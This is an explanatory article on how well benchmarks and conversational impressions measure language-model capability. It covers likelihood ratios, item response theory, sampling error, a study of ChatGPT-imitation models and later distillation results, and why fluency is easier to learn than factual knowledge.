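# Benchmarks and conversational impressions as evidence of what language models can do

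## Capability, fluency and the strength of evidence

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given some writing, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, appends it and repeats. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Because the output is ordinary prose, anyone can try a model by talking to it, and many people judge models this way. Developers and researchers rely more on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules, given to every model in the same form. Conversations and benchmarks can rank the same models differently, so it matters how strong each is as evidence of what a model can do.

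### Models and the people who try them

Training sets a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that turn input text into probabilities. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested six Qwen3 models ranging from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters.

Language models are trained in two stages. In the first, the model predicts each next token in a huge amount of text, and after each prediction the training program adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The resulting base model has learned a great deal, but it only continues documents, so it may follow a question with four more questions, as an exam paper would. In the second and far smaller stage, post-training, developers train the base model on sample conversations and on ratings of its replies until it answers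 as a chat assistant should.

Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, stress that people who chat with a model use a system made up of the model, a user interface, and code that assembles the prompt. They recorded 1,015 sessions in which people chatted, solved crosswords or answered quiz questions with a model's help, typing a query, reading the reply, rewording and trying again. Someone trying out a new model does much the same with a less definite goal. They ask about their own field, request a poem or try a favourite riddle, and read the replies for tone and apparent sense. The resulting judgement is a conversational impression, made without fixed questions or an answer key. Informal testing, or vibe-testing, is a little more deliberate because testers bring their own prompts, perhaps the same ones each time, but they still judge by eye.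 An arena collects such judgements in bulk on a website where users compare replies from two unnamed models and vote.

A structured evaluation is any assessment whose tasks, criteria and scoring are fixed before anyone sees the answers. Benchmarks are one kind. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to high-school government.

### Capability and fluency

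Capability here means what a model can reliably do across a stated range of tasks. Researchers use the word in different ways, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists the lack of a rigorous definition among the field's open problems. One of its proposals is to specify the inputs on which the model behaves like a function that does the task correctly. "Adds whole numbers of up to ten digits" meets that standard, but "good at maths" is too vague unless someone specifies which maths. An alternative is to look inside the network for a circuit that can do the task, whether or not the model ever uses it. Neither a chat nor a benchmark could establish whether such a circuit exists, so the behavioural definition is the relevant one for comparing them.

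Text is fluent when it is grammatical, coherent, well organised and fitting in tone, whether or not its content is true. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) includes a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. Suppose a model replies, "Virgil van Dijk scored from open play late in the second half, bringing the Netherlands back into the match." The sentence is fluent but false, because the scorer was Wout Weghorst. Replacing van Dijk's name with Weghorst's would make it true but no more fluent. A reader who neither knows the answer nor looks it up therefore can't tell from the sentence whether it is true.

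A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The model could instead have abstained, by declining to answer or responding "I don't know". Factual recall means answering from the model's parameters alone, without search or documents. The chat product may well have a search tool, which could give the user the right name even if the model cannot recall it.

One fluent but false sentence proves only that a model can be fluent without being capable. A person who speaks well about football often knows football, and fluent text might still be a useful sign of capability even if it sometimes misleads. Its usefulness depends on how often strong models produce it compared with weak ones.

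### Strength of evidence as a ratio

Suppose someone wants to know whether an unfamiliar model is a strong one or a weak one. A good reply supports "strong" to the extent that a strong model would produce such a reply more often. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(observation if the model is strong) / P(observation if the model is weak)

The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

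In an invented example, a strong model replies fluently 99% of the time and a weak one 97%. A fluent reply then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02, which raises an observer's confidence that the model is the strong one from 50% to 50.5%. If the observer instead asks for an obscure fact of a kind that the strong model knows 60% of the time and the weak one 20%, a right answer has a ratio of 3 and raises that confidence from 50% to 75%. Right answers to three independent questions of this kind have a combined ratio of 27, which raises it to about 96%. Matching a single right answer would take about 54 fluent replies if the replies were independent. The real number would be higher, because a model that has written one fluent paragraph will almost certainly write another.

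A wrong answer to the obscure question is also evidence, and its ratio of 0.4/0.8 halves the odds that the model is strong. A garbled reply is stronger evidence of weakness, since its ratio of 0.01/0.03 cuts those odds to a third. But even the weak model garbles only three replies in a hundred, so a short chat will probably contain none.

These ratios depend on which two models are being compared. If the other model garbled four replies in ten, a fluent reply would have a ratio of 1.65, and six of them would be strong evidence. Fluency is weak evidence only when both models are highly fluent. The ratio of 3 applies only if the observer finds out that the answer was right, so asking hard questions in a chat does not help much unless somebody checks the answers. Someone who doesn't know whether the right answer is Weghorst or van Dijk has observed only a confident answer, and if both models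 are equally likely to give one, the ratio falls back to 1.

### Which questions separate models

The 60% and 20% above came from nowhere. To get real figures, researchers borrow item response theory from educational testing, where it describes how students of different ability fare on different exam questions. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, trace the usual two-parameter form to work by Birnbaum in 1968:

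P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a given model answers a given question correctly, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and b is the question's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose ability equals b has an even chance of answering correctly. The question's discrimination, a, sets how steeply P rises as θ passes b, and exp is the exponential function. Researchers can't observe a, b or θ directly, so they collect many models' right and wrong answers to many questions and find the values that fit them best.

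Take a weaker model with θ = 0 and a stronger one with θ = 1, and four made-up questions.

| Question | a | b | Weaker model right | Stronger model right | Likelihood ratio of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched | 2 | 0.5 | 27% | 73% | 2.7 |
| Too easy | 2 | −3 | 99.8% | 99.97% | 1.002 |
| Too hard | 2 | 4 | 0.03% | 0.25% | 7.4 |
| Poorly discriminating | 0.2 | 0.5 | 47.5% | 52.5% | 1.1 |

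Both models get the easy question right, so a right answer doesn't help distinguish them. A right answer to the hard question is stronger evidence, with a ratio of 7.4, but the stronger model would produce one only about once in 400 tries. Both models nearly always fail, and a wrong answer has a ratio of 0.998, so it is very weak evidence. If the question is multiple choice with four options, both models can get 25% by guessing, and the ratio for a right answer drops to about 1.006. When all the models in a comparison write well, fluency, like a right answer to the easy question, does little to distinguish them.

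Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) quantify this point in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. A question provides a²P(1 − P) of information about a model's ability, where P is the probability that the model answers correctly and a measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The information is greatest when P is 50%, and at 99% it is about a twenty-fifth of that maximum. Their method updates its estimate of the model's ability during the test and chooses each next question to suit. On MMLU, it produced steadier scores than random sampling and better predicted how models rank on a related test, with a fiftieth of the questions.

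Applying item response theory to real benchmarks shows that many questions do little to distinguish between models. Land and Bikel assembled nearly 21,000 questions and 114 models from 2023 to 2026, but had to discard 8% of the questions before fitting anything because every text-generating model gave the same answer, usually the right one. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fitted MMLU with records from 6,544 model entries and found that discrimination varied widely by subject. It averaged 1.93 in high-school government and politics and 0.16 in high-school mathematics, where 121 of the 270 questions had a slope of zero. (Their formula carries an extra factor of 1.702, so the two averages correspond to about 3.3 and 0.27 in the notation above.) Almost all the records come from models that had to choose an option at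 once, with no written working, and the mathematics questions were very hard for those models, so the low average does not show that mathematics cannot tell models apart.

A question with a checkable answer can fail to separate models in the same way. Hu and colleagues asked their six Qwen3 models each question twenty times. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, 62% of the questions showed no fitted gain in accuracy from the weakest model to the strongest.

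How well a question separates models also depends on which models are compared. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, analysed 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks with twelve models, four of which they chose because they were weak. Few questions had a difficulty above 1.0, while the best models had abilities above 3.0. When the researchers kept only the 400 or 1,000 most discriminating questions and removed the weak models, the remaining models all scored the same. Those questions had only separated models into broad tiers. When the researchers instead picked 1,000 questions for how much information they gave about the models' abilities, the strong models' ranking agreed closely with a ranking from arena votes (a rank correlation of 0.90, against 0.24 for the full set of questions). The exact figures are fragile with so few models, but questions that discriminate well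 in general clearly may not separate the leading models.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are close together but low, the paper calls this stagnation, because a better model may still score much higher. The paper's saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the expected noise, and it rated 29 of 60 benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. That count depends on an adjustment for test size. To keep very large tests from dominating, the researchers calculated the index as if a test of n questions had only √n. When they removed this adjustment, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, though their order from least to most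 saturated changed very little.

MMLU is an example of saturation. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), several leading models score above 90 on it, and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report a score, though they may have other reasons for leaving it out. The Indian models in that comparison have their strongest results on MMLU, so a benchmark that no longer separates the leading models can still separate weaker ones. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation may also be good news, if it means that models have mastered the task.

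*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that the formula assumes a single order for all models, so that on any given question the model with the higher θ is more likely to succeed. This assumption deserves some suspicion, because real models have specialities. In Takayama and Shimizu's data, a single underlying dimension accounts for 64% of the variation in high-school psychology but only 26% in abstract algebra. They also warn that "ability" in this sense means performance on one benchmark under one procedure, and should not be taken for general intelligence.

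### How many questions it takes

A score is also partly luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests thinking of a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set. The aim is to learn the model's success rate on the whole set, and a different draw would have given a somewhat different score. For questions marked right or wrong, with a score s on n questions, the typical size of that error is

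standard error = √(s(1 − s)/n)

and a 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either way. A model that gets 70% on 20 prompts has a standard error of about 10 points, so the interval stretches 20 points in each direction, from 50% to 90%. On 4,326 questions, the length of the factual-recall test SimpleQA, the same 70% is uncertain by about 1.4 points.

The 20-point figure is crude for very small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show by simulation that the usual formula tends to give intervals that are too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The formula fails when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. A score of 20 out of 20, for example, gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. They recommend the Wilson interval, among other methods. It runs from about 48% to 85% for a score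 of 14 out of 20, and from about 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20.

The difference between two models' scores carries the sampling error of both. If one gets 70% and another 50% on separate sets of 20 prompts, the 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 30 points and could easily be chance. With 4,326 questions each, the margin would be 2 points. Giving both models the same questions helps, because models tend to get the same ones wrong. In Miller's example, this removes a third of the variance (the square of the standard error). Repeating questions also helps, since a model may answer differently on a second try. In another of Miller's examples, asking every question twice cuts the variance by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

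Related questions also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and Miller found that allowing for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large. Similarly, twenty exchanges about Roman history in one chat may provide only as much evidence as a few independent exchanges.

Even on a large benchmark, a small gap between two models' scores can be due to chance. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the scores of nine models from 2024 and earlier on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) could be due to chance. Three is an upper bound, because a question-by-question comparison might have confirmed some of those gaps, but the models' answers to individual questions were not public.

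A small test can still be useful. On 20 of the obscure questions from earlier, the strong model would get about 12 right and the weak one about 4, and those results rarely overlap. Twenty checked answers can therefore distinguish very unequal models, but they are too few to rank models that are nearly equal. An error bar, however wide, accounts only for random variation in which questions were sampled. If the tester picked prompts that happen to suit one model, or the answer key is wrong, more questions of the same kind will make the score more precise without correcting the error.

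### The argument in four premises

The case for preferring structured tests to conversational impressions rests on four claims:

1. Models of unequal capability can be equally fluent.
2. Readers in conversation seldom check content.
3. Questions with checkable answers get different success rates from different models.
4. Those rates reflect capability, not preparation for the test.

Structured tests are therefore said to be stronger evidence of capability than conversational impressions. Because this claim is comparative, it would still hold if benchmarks had many flaws, as long as impressions were worse.

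All four premises are empirical, and each bears on a likelihood ratio. If the first is true, a fluent reply has a ratio near 1. If the second is true, the observer gets no stronger evidence from the conversation, because people don't look up what models tell them. If they did, a chat would become a small test with an answer key, and the observer could get the ratio of 3. The third gives a benchmark ratios well above 1, but it holds only for some questions, as the MMLU and PopQA figures show.

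The fourth premise concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Suppose the weak model's training data included the obscure questions and their answers, which researchers call contamination. It now gets 60% of them right instead of 20%, but is no better at anything else. A right answer now has a ratio of 0.6/0.6, or 1, which makes it weaker evidence than a fluent reply.

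## An experiment in which raters saw parity and benchmarks did not

Early in 2023, several groups built inexpensive chatbots by imitating ChatGPT. They took a base model with downloadable parameters, usually Meta's LLaMA, and fine-tuned it, continuing its training on a much smaller set of examples made up of ChatGPT's replies. The developers of one chatbot, Vicuna, reported that it had reached 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4. Many people in the technology industry came to believe that the companies with the best models would soon lose their advantage.

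Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested these claims of near-parity in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* by training their own imitation models and evaluating them with both human raters and benchmarks. The two sets of results differed sharply, which makes the study the clearest early evidence that models of unequal capability can be equally fluent.

### How the study worked

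The researchers started from three base models: GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. They collected ChatGPT's replies from the public web, including about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. They fine-tuned the models on different amounts of this material, up to 150 million tokens. They estimated that even the largest amount was around a thousand times smaller than the text the base models had already learned from.

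For the human evaluation, the researchers recruited 71 crowd workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and used 255 prompts kept out of the training data. A worker saw a prompt and two unlabelled replies in random order, one from ChatGPT and one from an imitation model, and either picked the better reply or called them equal. Three workers rated each pair, and the majority decided the result.

The same models were also tested on four benchmarks. Natural Questions tests knowledge of short facts, the kind found on Wikipedia, such as who sang a particular song. MMLU is the multiple-choice test of 57 subjects described earlier. HumanEval involves writing short computer programs, which are then run to check whether they work. GSM8K consists of multi-step school mathematics problems.

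### Ratings, scores and style

The crowd workers rated about 70% of the 13-billion-parameter imitation model's replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better. This figure includes ties, so it indicates rough parity, not superiority. If two models were identical, and raters called 40% of pairs equal and split the rest evenly, each model would also be rated equal or better 70% of the time. With 255 prompts, the sampling error is about plus or minus 6 points.

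On Natural Questions, the same kind of training lowered the score. LLaMA-13B answered 20% of the questions correctly before training on ChatGPT's conversations and 15% afterwards. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 17% to 10%. ChatGPT scored 31%. The imitation models' scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K also did not improve, however much imitation data the researchers added. The training modestly improved summaries of news articles, with the larger model's score for word overlap with human summaries rising from 27.3 to 30.7, compared with ChatGPT's 39.9.

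To find out what the raters had responded to, Gudibande and colleagues compared the style of the replies. They also compared two ChatGPT replies to each prompt, which gave a rough ceiling for how similar an imitation could be.

| Measure | LLaMA before imitation | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
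| Has a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's reply | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The imitation models picked up ChatGPT's authoritative tone almost at once, and with more data they used lists nearly as consistently as ChatGPT. ChatGPT and the 13-billion-parameter imitation both sounded authoritative in 98% of replies, so an authoritative tone is no evidence of which one wrote a reply. A correct answer on Natural Questions favours ChatGPT by a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, since ChatGPT answered 31% of the questions correctly and the imitation answered 15%.

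### The same form with the wrong content

The paper includes two replies to the question of how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE. REINFORCE and actor-critic algorithms are both methods of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. With REINFORCE, the program makes a series of choices, adds up the reward that follows and adjusts itself to make the choices that led to high reward more probable. The total depends heavily on luck, so learning is noisy. An actor-critic algorithm keeps the part that chooses, called the actor or the policy, and adds a critic that learns to estimate how much reward to expect from each situation. Judging each choice against that estimate gives a steadier signal.

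ChatGPT's reply has an overview, three numbered differences and a summary. The reply is mostly right, and it correctly explains that adding a critic reduces the noise in learning. Its first point is weaker, because the technique it presents as special to actor-critic algorithms also works with REINFORCE.

The imitation model's reply also has an overview, a numbered list of four differences and a closing summary. According to the list, REINFORCE uses a separate critic and a separate actor for each action, and learns the policy and the actor separately. In fact, it has no critic and only one actor, and the actor is the policy. The last item refers to a critic again. Anyone who had taken a course in reinforcement learning would reject the reply within seconds, but it looks as competent as ChatGPT's to anyone else.

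### How far the result supports the premise

The human study and the benchmarks covered different tasks. Gudibande and colleagues removed coding prompts from the human study because crowd workers could not check them reliably, so the raters saw no tasks like those in HumanEval. Someone who tried to run the two models' programs might have quickly noticed a difference in quality. In a sample of the ShareGPT prompts, the largest group (31%) asked the model to compose something, and only 16% were general questions. If the 255 test prompts were similar, many of them had few facts to get wrong, and the imitation model's birthday poem may have been as good as ChatGPT's. In that case the raters were right about the tasks they saw, and the mistake was to treat their ratings as a measure of general ability.

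The raters were partly rewarding a real improvement. The base models often failed to do what the prompt asked, while the imitation models stayed on task, which made them more useful even if they had gained no knowledge.

The raters' lack of expertise probably explains part of the disagreement, and the researchers recommend expert raters and harder prompts, but it may not explain all of it. When GPT-4 judged the same comparisons, using the procedure behind Vicuna's 90%, its ratings followed the same pattern as the crowd's, with only a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT. Its ratings stayed roughly flat as the imitation data grew, even though it had far more knowledge of most subjects than a typical crowd worker. The judge in Vicuna's evaluation could be swayed in the same way as the crowd, so a result of 90% was compatible with a large gap in factual knowledge.

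Ratings from both the crowd and GPT-4 reflected capability to some extent. When the researchers kept the imitation data the same and used a larger base model, both sets of ratings rose, as did the benchmark scores. But the base models differed widely, from a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019 to a 13-billion-parameter model from 2023. Conversational impressions can therefore distinguish models when one is weak enough. In this study, they failed to distinguish the best imitation model from ChatGPT, which was the comparison behind the claims of near-parity.

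The drop from 20% to 15% on Natural Questions does not prove that the model forgot facts, because the scoring accepted only an exact match with the expected answer. A model that has just learned to chat may phrase a fact it knows in a way that doesn't match. The researchers suspect that conversational training conflicted with the test format in this way. Such a conflict is a weaker explanation for the gap that remained between the imitation models and ChatGPT, because ChatGPT is also a chat model and was scored the same way.

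ChatGPT's training data, which OpenAI had not disclosed, may have contained some of the test questions, so the true gap could be smaller than the one measured. This would not affect the comparison between LLaMA before and after imitation, because both versions shared the same earlier training. Contamination could explain the whole gap only if it had inflated ChatGPT's results on four quite different benchmarks.

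Another experiment in the study shows that a benchmark score can also mislead. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and fine-tuned LLaMA on those alone. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 17% to 22%, and the 13-billion-parameter model rose from 20% to 27%, closing nearly two thirds of its gap to ChatGPT, which scored 31%. So few examples can't have supplied many of the facts in the test. More likely, the models learned to give what they already knew in the short form that the scoring required. A buyer who compared only the 27% and the 31% would have wrongly concluded, much as the crowd workers did, that the two models were nearly equal. In this case, the other three benchmarks could have corrected the error.

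### What later training results have changed

In the preprint of the study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) concluded that imitation was a false promise. They argued that, with the methods of the time, only an unwieldy amount of imitation data or a better base model could close the gap. The published version more mildly describes imitation as falling short in many ways. Both versions make an exception for imitation aimed at one narrow task.

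This is now out of date as a general verdict on copying stronger models. Since 2025, many developers have trained small models on reasoning traces, the long worked solutions that some models write before giving a final answer. Training a smaller model on another model's output is called distillation. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, fine-tuned several small models on 800,000 samples from the much larger model DeepSeek-R1. One with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for school students, where GPT-4o scored 9.3%. The contest has only 30 questions, so the difference is uncertain by about 20 points, but at 46 points it is still more than twice the uncertainty.

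The gains were uneven. The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, also beat GPT-4o on the AIME, scoring 28.9%. But on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, it scored 33.8%, while GPT-4o scored 49.9%.

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, found a similar pattern with 1.2 million traces. Their training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 24.0 to 55.3 on average across twelve benchmarks. To guard against contamination, they removed training examples that closely resembled test questions and left four benchmarks unused until they had settled on a method. The score rose from 8.0% to 53.3% on one of these, the 2025 AIME, but fell from 12.7% to 10.2% on another, the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions.

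Distillation can also pass on practical skills. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 100,000 records of another model carrying out tasks on a computer. The fine-tuned model solved 54.0% of the real software problems in the benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, up from 29.1% before.

Larger datasets alone can't explain the change since 2023. Developers do now use far more data. If the traces in *OpenThoughts* averaged only 1,000 tokens, they would total eight times the largest imitation set Gudibande and colleagues used. But Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, got large gains from sets of roughly 30 million tokens, a fifth the size of that imitation set. The quality of the base models and the kind of text being copied must matter as well. A trace contains the intermediate steps of a solution,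 while most of ChatGPT's replies from 2023 gave the student model only a finished answer.

Yu and colleagues also investigated what students learn from traces. They generated solutions to 3,000 mathematics problems, sorted them by whether they reached the right answer, and trained one copy of each student on each set. The students trained only on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained only on right ones. They even improved on the training problems, although every solution to those problems in their training data was wrong. The researchers conclude that traces mainly teach a way of working, such as breaking a problem into parts and completing a derivation, which helps a model use knowledge it already has.

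Part of the improvement may have come simply from the students learning to finish their answers. Before training, two of them scored 14.4% and 16.2% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing among the four options would give 25%. They must often have failed to produce a usable answer, and any training that fixed this would have raised their scores.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports a related result from a smaller experiment, which trained a student model on a teacher model's reasoning patterns but not on its knowledge. The student's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 60% to 68%, but the range of problems it could solve when allowed many attempts did not widen. That range grew only when the training also added new knowledge.

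Factual recall has remained much harder to copy. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter student model to match the probabilities that a 7-billion-parameter teacher assigned to each possible next token, which gives the student more information than the teacher's written text alone. They tested it on three of the four benchmarks from the 2023 study, among others. Compared with ordinary training on the same documents, distillation raised the GSM8K score from 40.4% to 57.8% and the MMLU score from 43.6% to 49.5%, but left the Natural Questions score slightly lower, at 24.7% against 25.5%. After both models received the same post-training as chat assistants, the distilled one was still well ahead on GSM8K (76.2% to 67.0%) and about level on Natural Questions (22.2% to 21.6%). Post-training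 lowered both models' scores for factual recall, as conversational training had in 2023.

Student models can also imitate the style of reasoning without learning to reason. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes small distilled models that copy a teacher's habits of pausing and reconsidering, with words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", but repeat themselves and never reach an answer. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out that a teacher can be too advanced for its student. Guha and colleagues got better results with traces from QwQ-32B than with traces from DeepSeek-R1, although DeepSeek-R1 scores higher on the benchmarks they were targeting.

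The claim about measurement has lasted better because it does not depend on whether imitation works. It requires only that training can change how replies come across without a matching change in what the model gets right. Guo and colleagues' results include a more recent example. They trained two models from the same base. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, they used only reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and it sometimes mixed languages in its replies. DeepSeek-R1 went through further stages, including training on human preferences. The two scored almost the same on the 2024 AIME (77.9% and 79.8%) and on the factual-recall test SimpleQA (30.3% and 30.1%). On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges which of two replies is better, R1-Zero won 24.7% of its comparisons and R1 won 87.6%. Some of that difference reflected real ability, since R1 was much better at following instructions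 and at several coding tasks. But a reader could not have inferred from the win rates that the two models were about equally good at contest mathematics and recalling facts.

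## Why fluency is cheap and factual knowledge is expensive

Most of the sentence "The museum opened in 1927" follows patterns that recur throughout English: the subject comes before the verb, the verb is in the past tense, and "in" introduces the year. A model that has learned these patterns can write "The museum opened in" about any museum. But the opening dates of other museums don't reveal this one's, so a model that has not stored the date and can't look it up can only guess or abstain.

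Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call such facts arbitrary, in contrast to systematic facts, such as the results of arithmetic, which follow from a rule. They proved that a well-calibrated base model, roughly one whose probabilities match how often things occur in text, must get some arbitrary facts wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives birthdays as an example. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should give false answers for at least 20% of birthdays. The same model will rarely misspell a word, because spelling has patterns it can learn. Post-training can teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know a birthday, but learning to abstain does not teach it the date.

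A model learns tone and layout as it learns grammar, by practicing the same patterns in nearly every training conversation. A confident opening, a numbered list and a closing summary, for example, suit replies on almost any subject. This fits the imitation study, in which models quickly picked up ChatGPT's style but did not get better at recalling facts.

### How much text and how large a model

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) measured how much text a model needs to learn grammar. It compared the MiniBERTas, twelve models trained on between 1 million and 1 billion words, with RoBERTa, which was trained on about 30 billion. These models fill in hidden words instead of continuing a text, so the study measured their knowledge of language, not their writing.

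In one test, the researchers left each model unchanged and trained a small separate program to identify features such as parts of speech from the model's internal numbers. About 90% of the improvement from the worst model to the best came within the first 20 million words of training text. The exception was a test of common sense, with sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where a reader has to know something about trophies and suitcases to work out what "it" means. Scores on such sentences rose substantially only between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

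Another test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differ by a single edit. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. After training on 100 million words, the models were within 9 points of human accuracy. They learned agreement, as in "the boy eats", almost entirely between 1 million and 10 million words, but needed up to 100 million for constructions in which a question word stands far from its verb. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to distance and partly to frequency, since nearly every sentence contains agreement and few contain the long-distance constructions. So even within grammar, rare patterns take more text to learn than common ones.

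In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked how small a model could be and still write coherent English. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using a vocabulary of about 1,500 words, roughly that of a three- or four-year-old. To keep the stories varied, each request included three random words that the story had to use. They trained small models on these stories, had each model complete about 50 unfinished stories ten times each, and asked GPT-4 to grade the endings out of 10. The first four models in the table were trained on these stories and have eight layers each.

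| Model | Parameters | Grammar | Consistency with the opening | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | about 1 million | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.68 |
| TinyStories | about 2.5 million | 7.23 | 7.10 | 5.97 |
| TinyStories | about 8 million | 7.72 | 8.02 | 6.54 |
| TinyStories | about 28 million | 8.34 | 8.95 | 6.85 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 |

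The model with 8 million parameters outscored GPT-2 large, which is more than 90 times its size. In one story that the models continued, a girl tastes some soup and makes a face. The largest GPT-2 model wrote that the soup was "too old" and had a character demand soup as fresh as someone's daughter. A 28-million-parameter TinyStories model wrote that the soup was bitter and that the girl's friend apologised and found her some bread and cheese.

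Eldan and Li conclude that small models can master grammar, while consistency and creativity need larger ones. The scores support this most clearly for creativity, where even the 28-million-parameter model falls well short of GPT-4. Consistency lags clearly behind grammar only in the smallest model. The comparison with GPT-2 is also uneven, because GPT-2 was trained on general web text and the small models were trained on exactly this kind of story. GPT-4 graded the results and had also helped write the training stories. The experiment establishes that grammar and a simple plot need very few parameters when the vocabulary and subject matter are narrow. Fluency on every subject takes more parameters, since the model has to learn each extra word and topic. Models of about 125 million parameters trained on general text rarely stayed coherent for more than a few words.

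*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares models trained on 100 million words or fewer. The best scored 81% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, while individual people score close to 90%. A model that continues text, as chatbots do, scored only 75% after 100 million words. On a test of rarer constructions, a model trained on 10 million words scored 65%, and it did little better than chance at forming questions. Most of these models were trained on the same text between three and ten times, so they processed more words than these totals suggest. Bazin and colleagues agree with Zhang and colleagues that much of the learning happens within 10 million words, but this applies mainly to common constructions.

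The shortfall hardly matters for judging current chatbots, which are trained on trillions of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) reviewed more than 250 studies and found that models already strongly preferred grammatical continuations in the vast majority of cases and learned most syntax early in training. The chatbots people compare today have all been trained far past that point.

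### What a fact costs

Researchers measure stored knowledge in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a founding year. If an institution could have been founded in any of about 500 years, specifying the right one takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. Better reasoning doesn't reduce this number, because the model can't infer the year from anything else it knows.

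In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many bits a model can hold by training models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They chose each person's name, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random, so they knew exactly how much information the biographies contained. From the models' accuracy, they calculated how much the models must have stored. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in varied wording, models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter. The models had learned the facts, not just the wording, and could answer questions about them after some further training.

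In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random strings of tokens instead. A random string has no pattern, so a model can predict it only by storing it. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter, measured by how much shorter a description of the strings became with the model's help. Models trained on ordinary text stored details of individual passages until they reached this limit, then began to replace some of those details with general patterns.

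The exact figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter in an experiment modelled on Morris and colleagues' experiment. But in all three studies, the total grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

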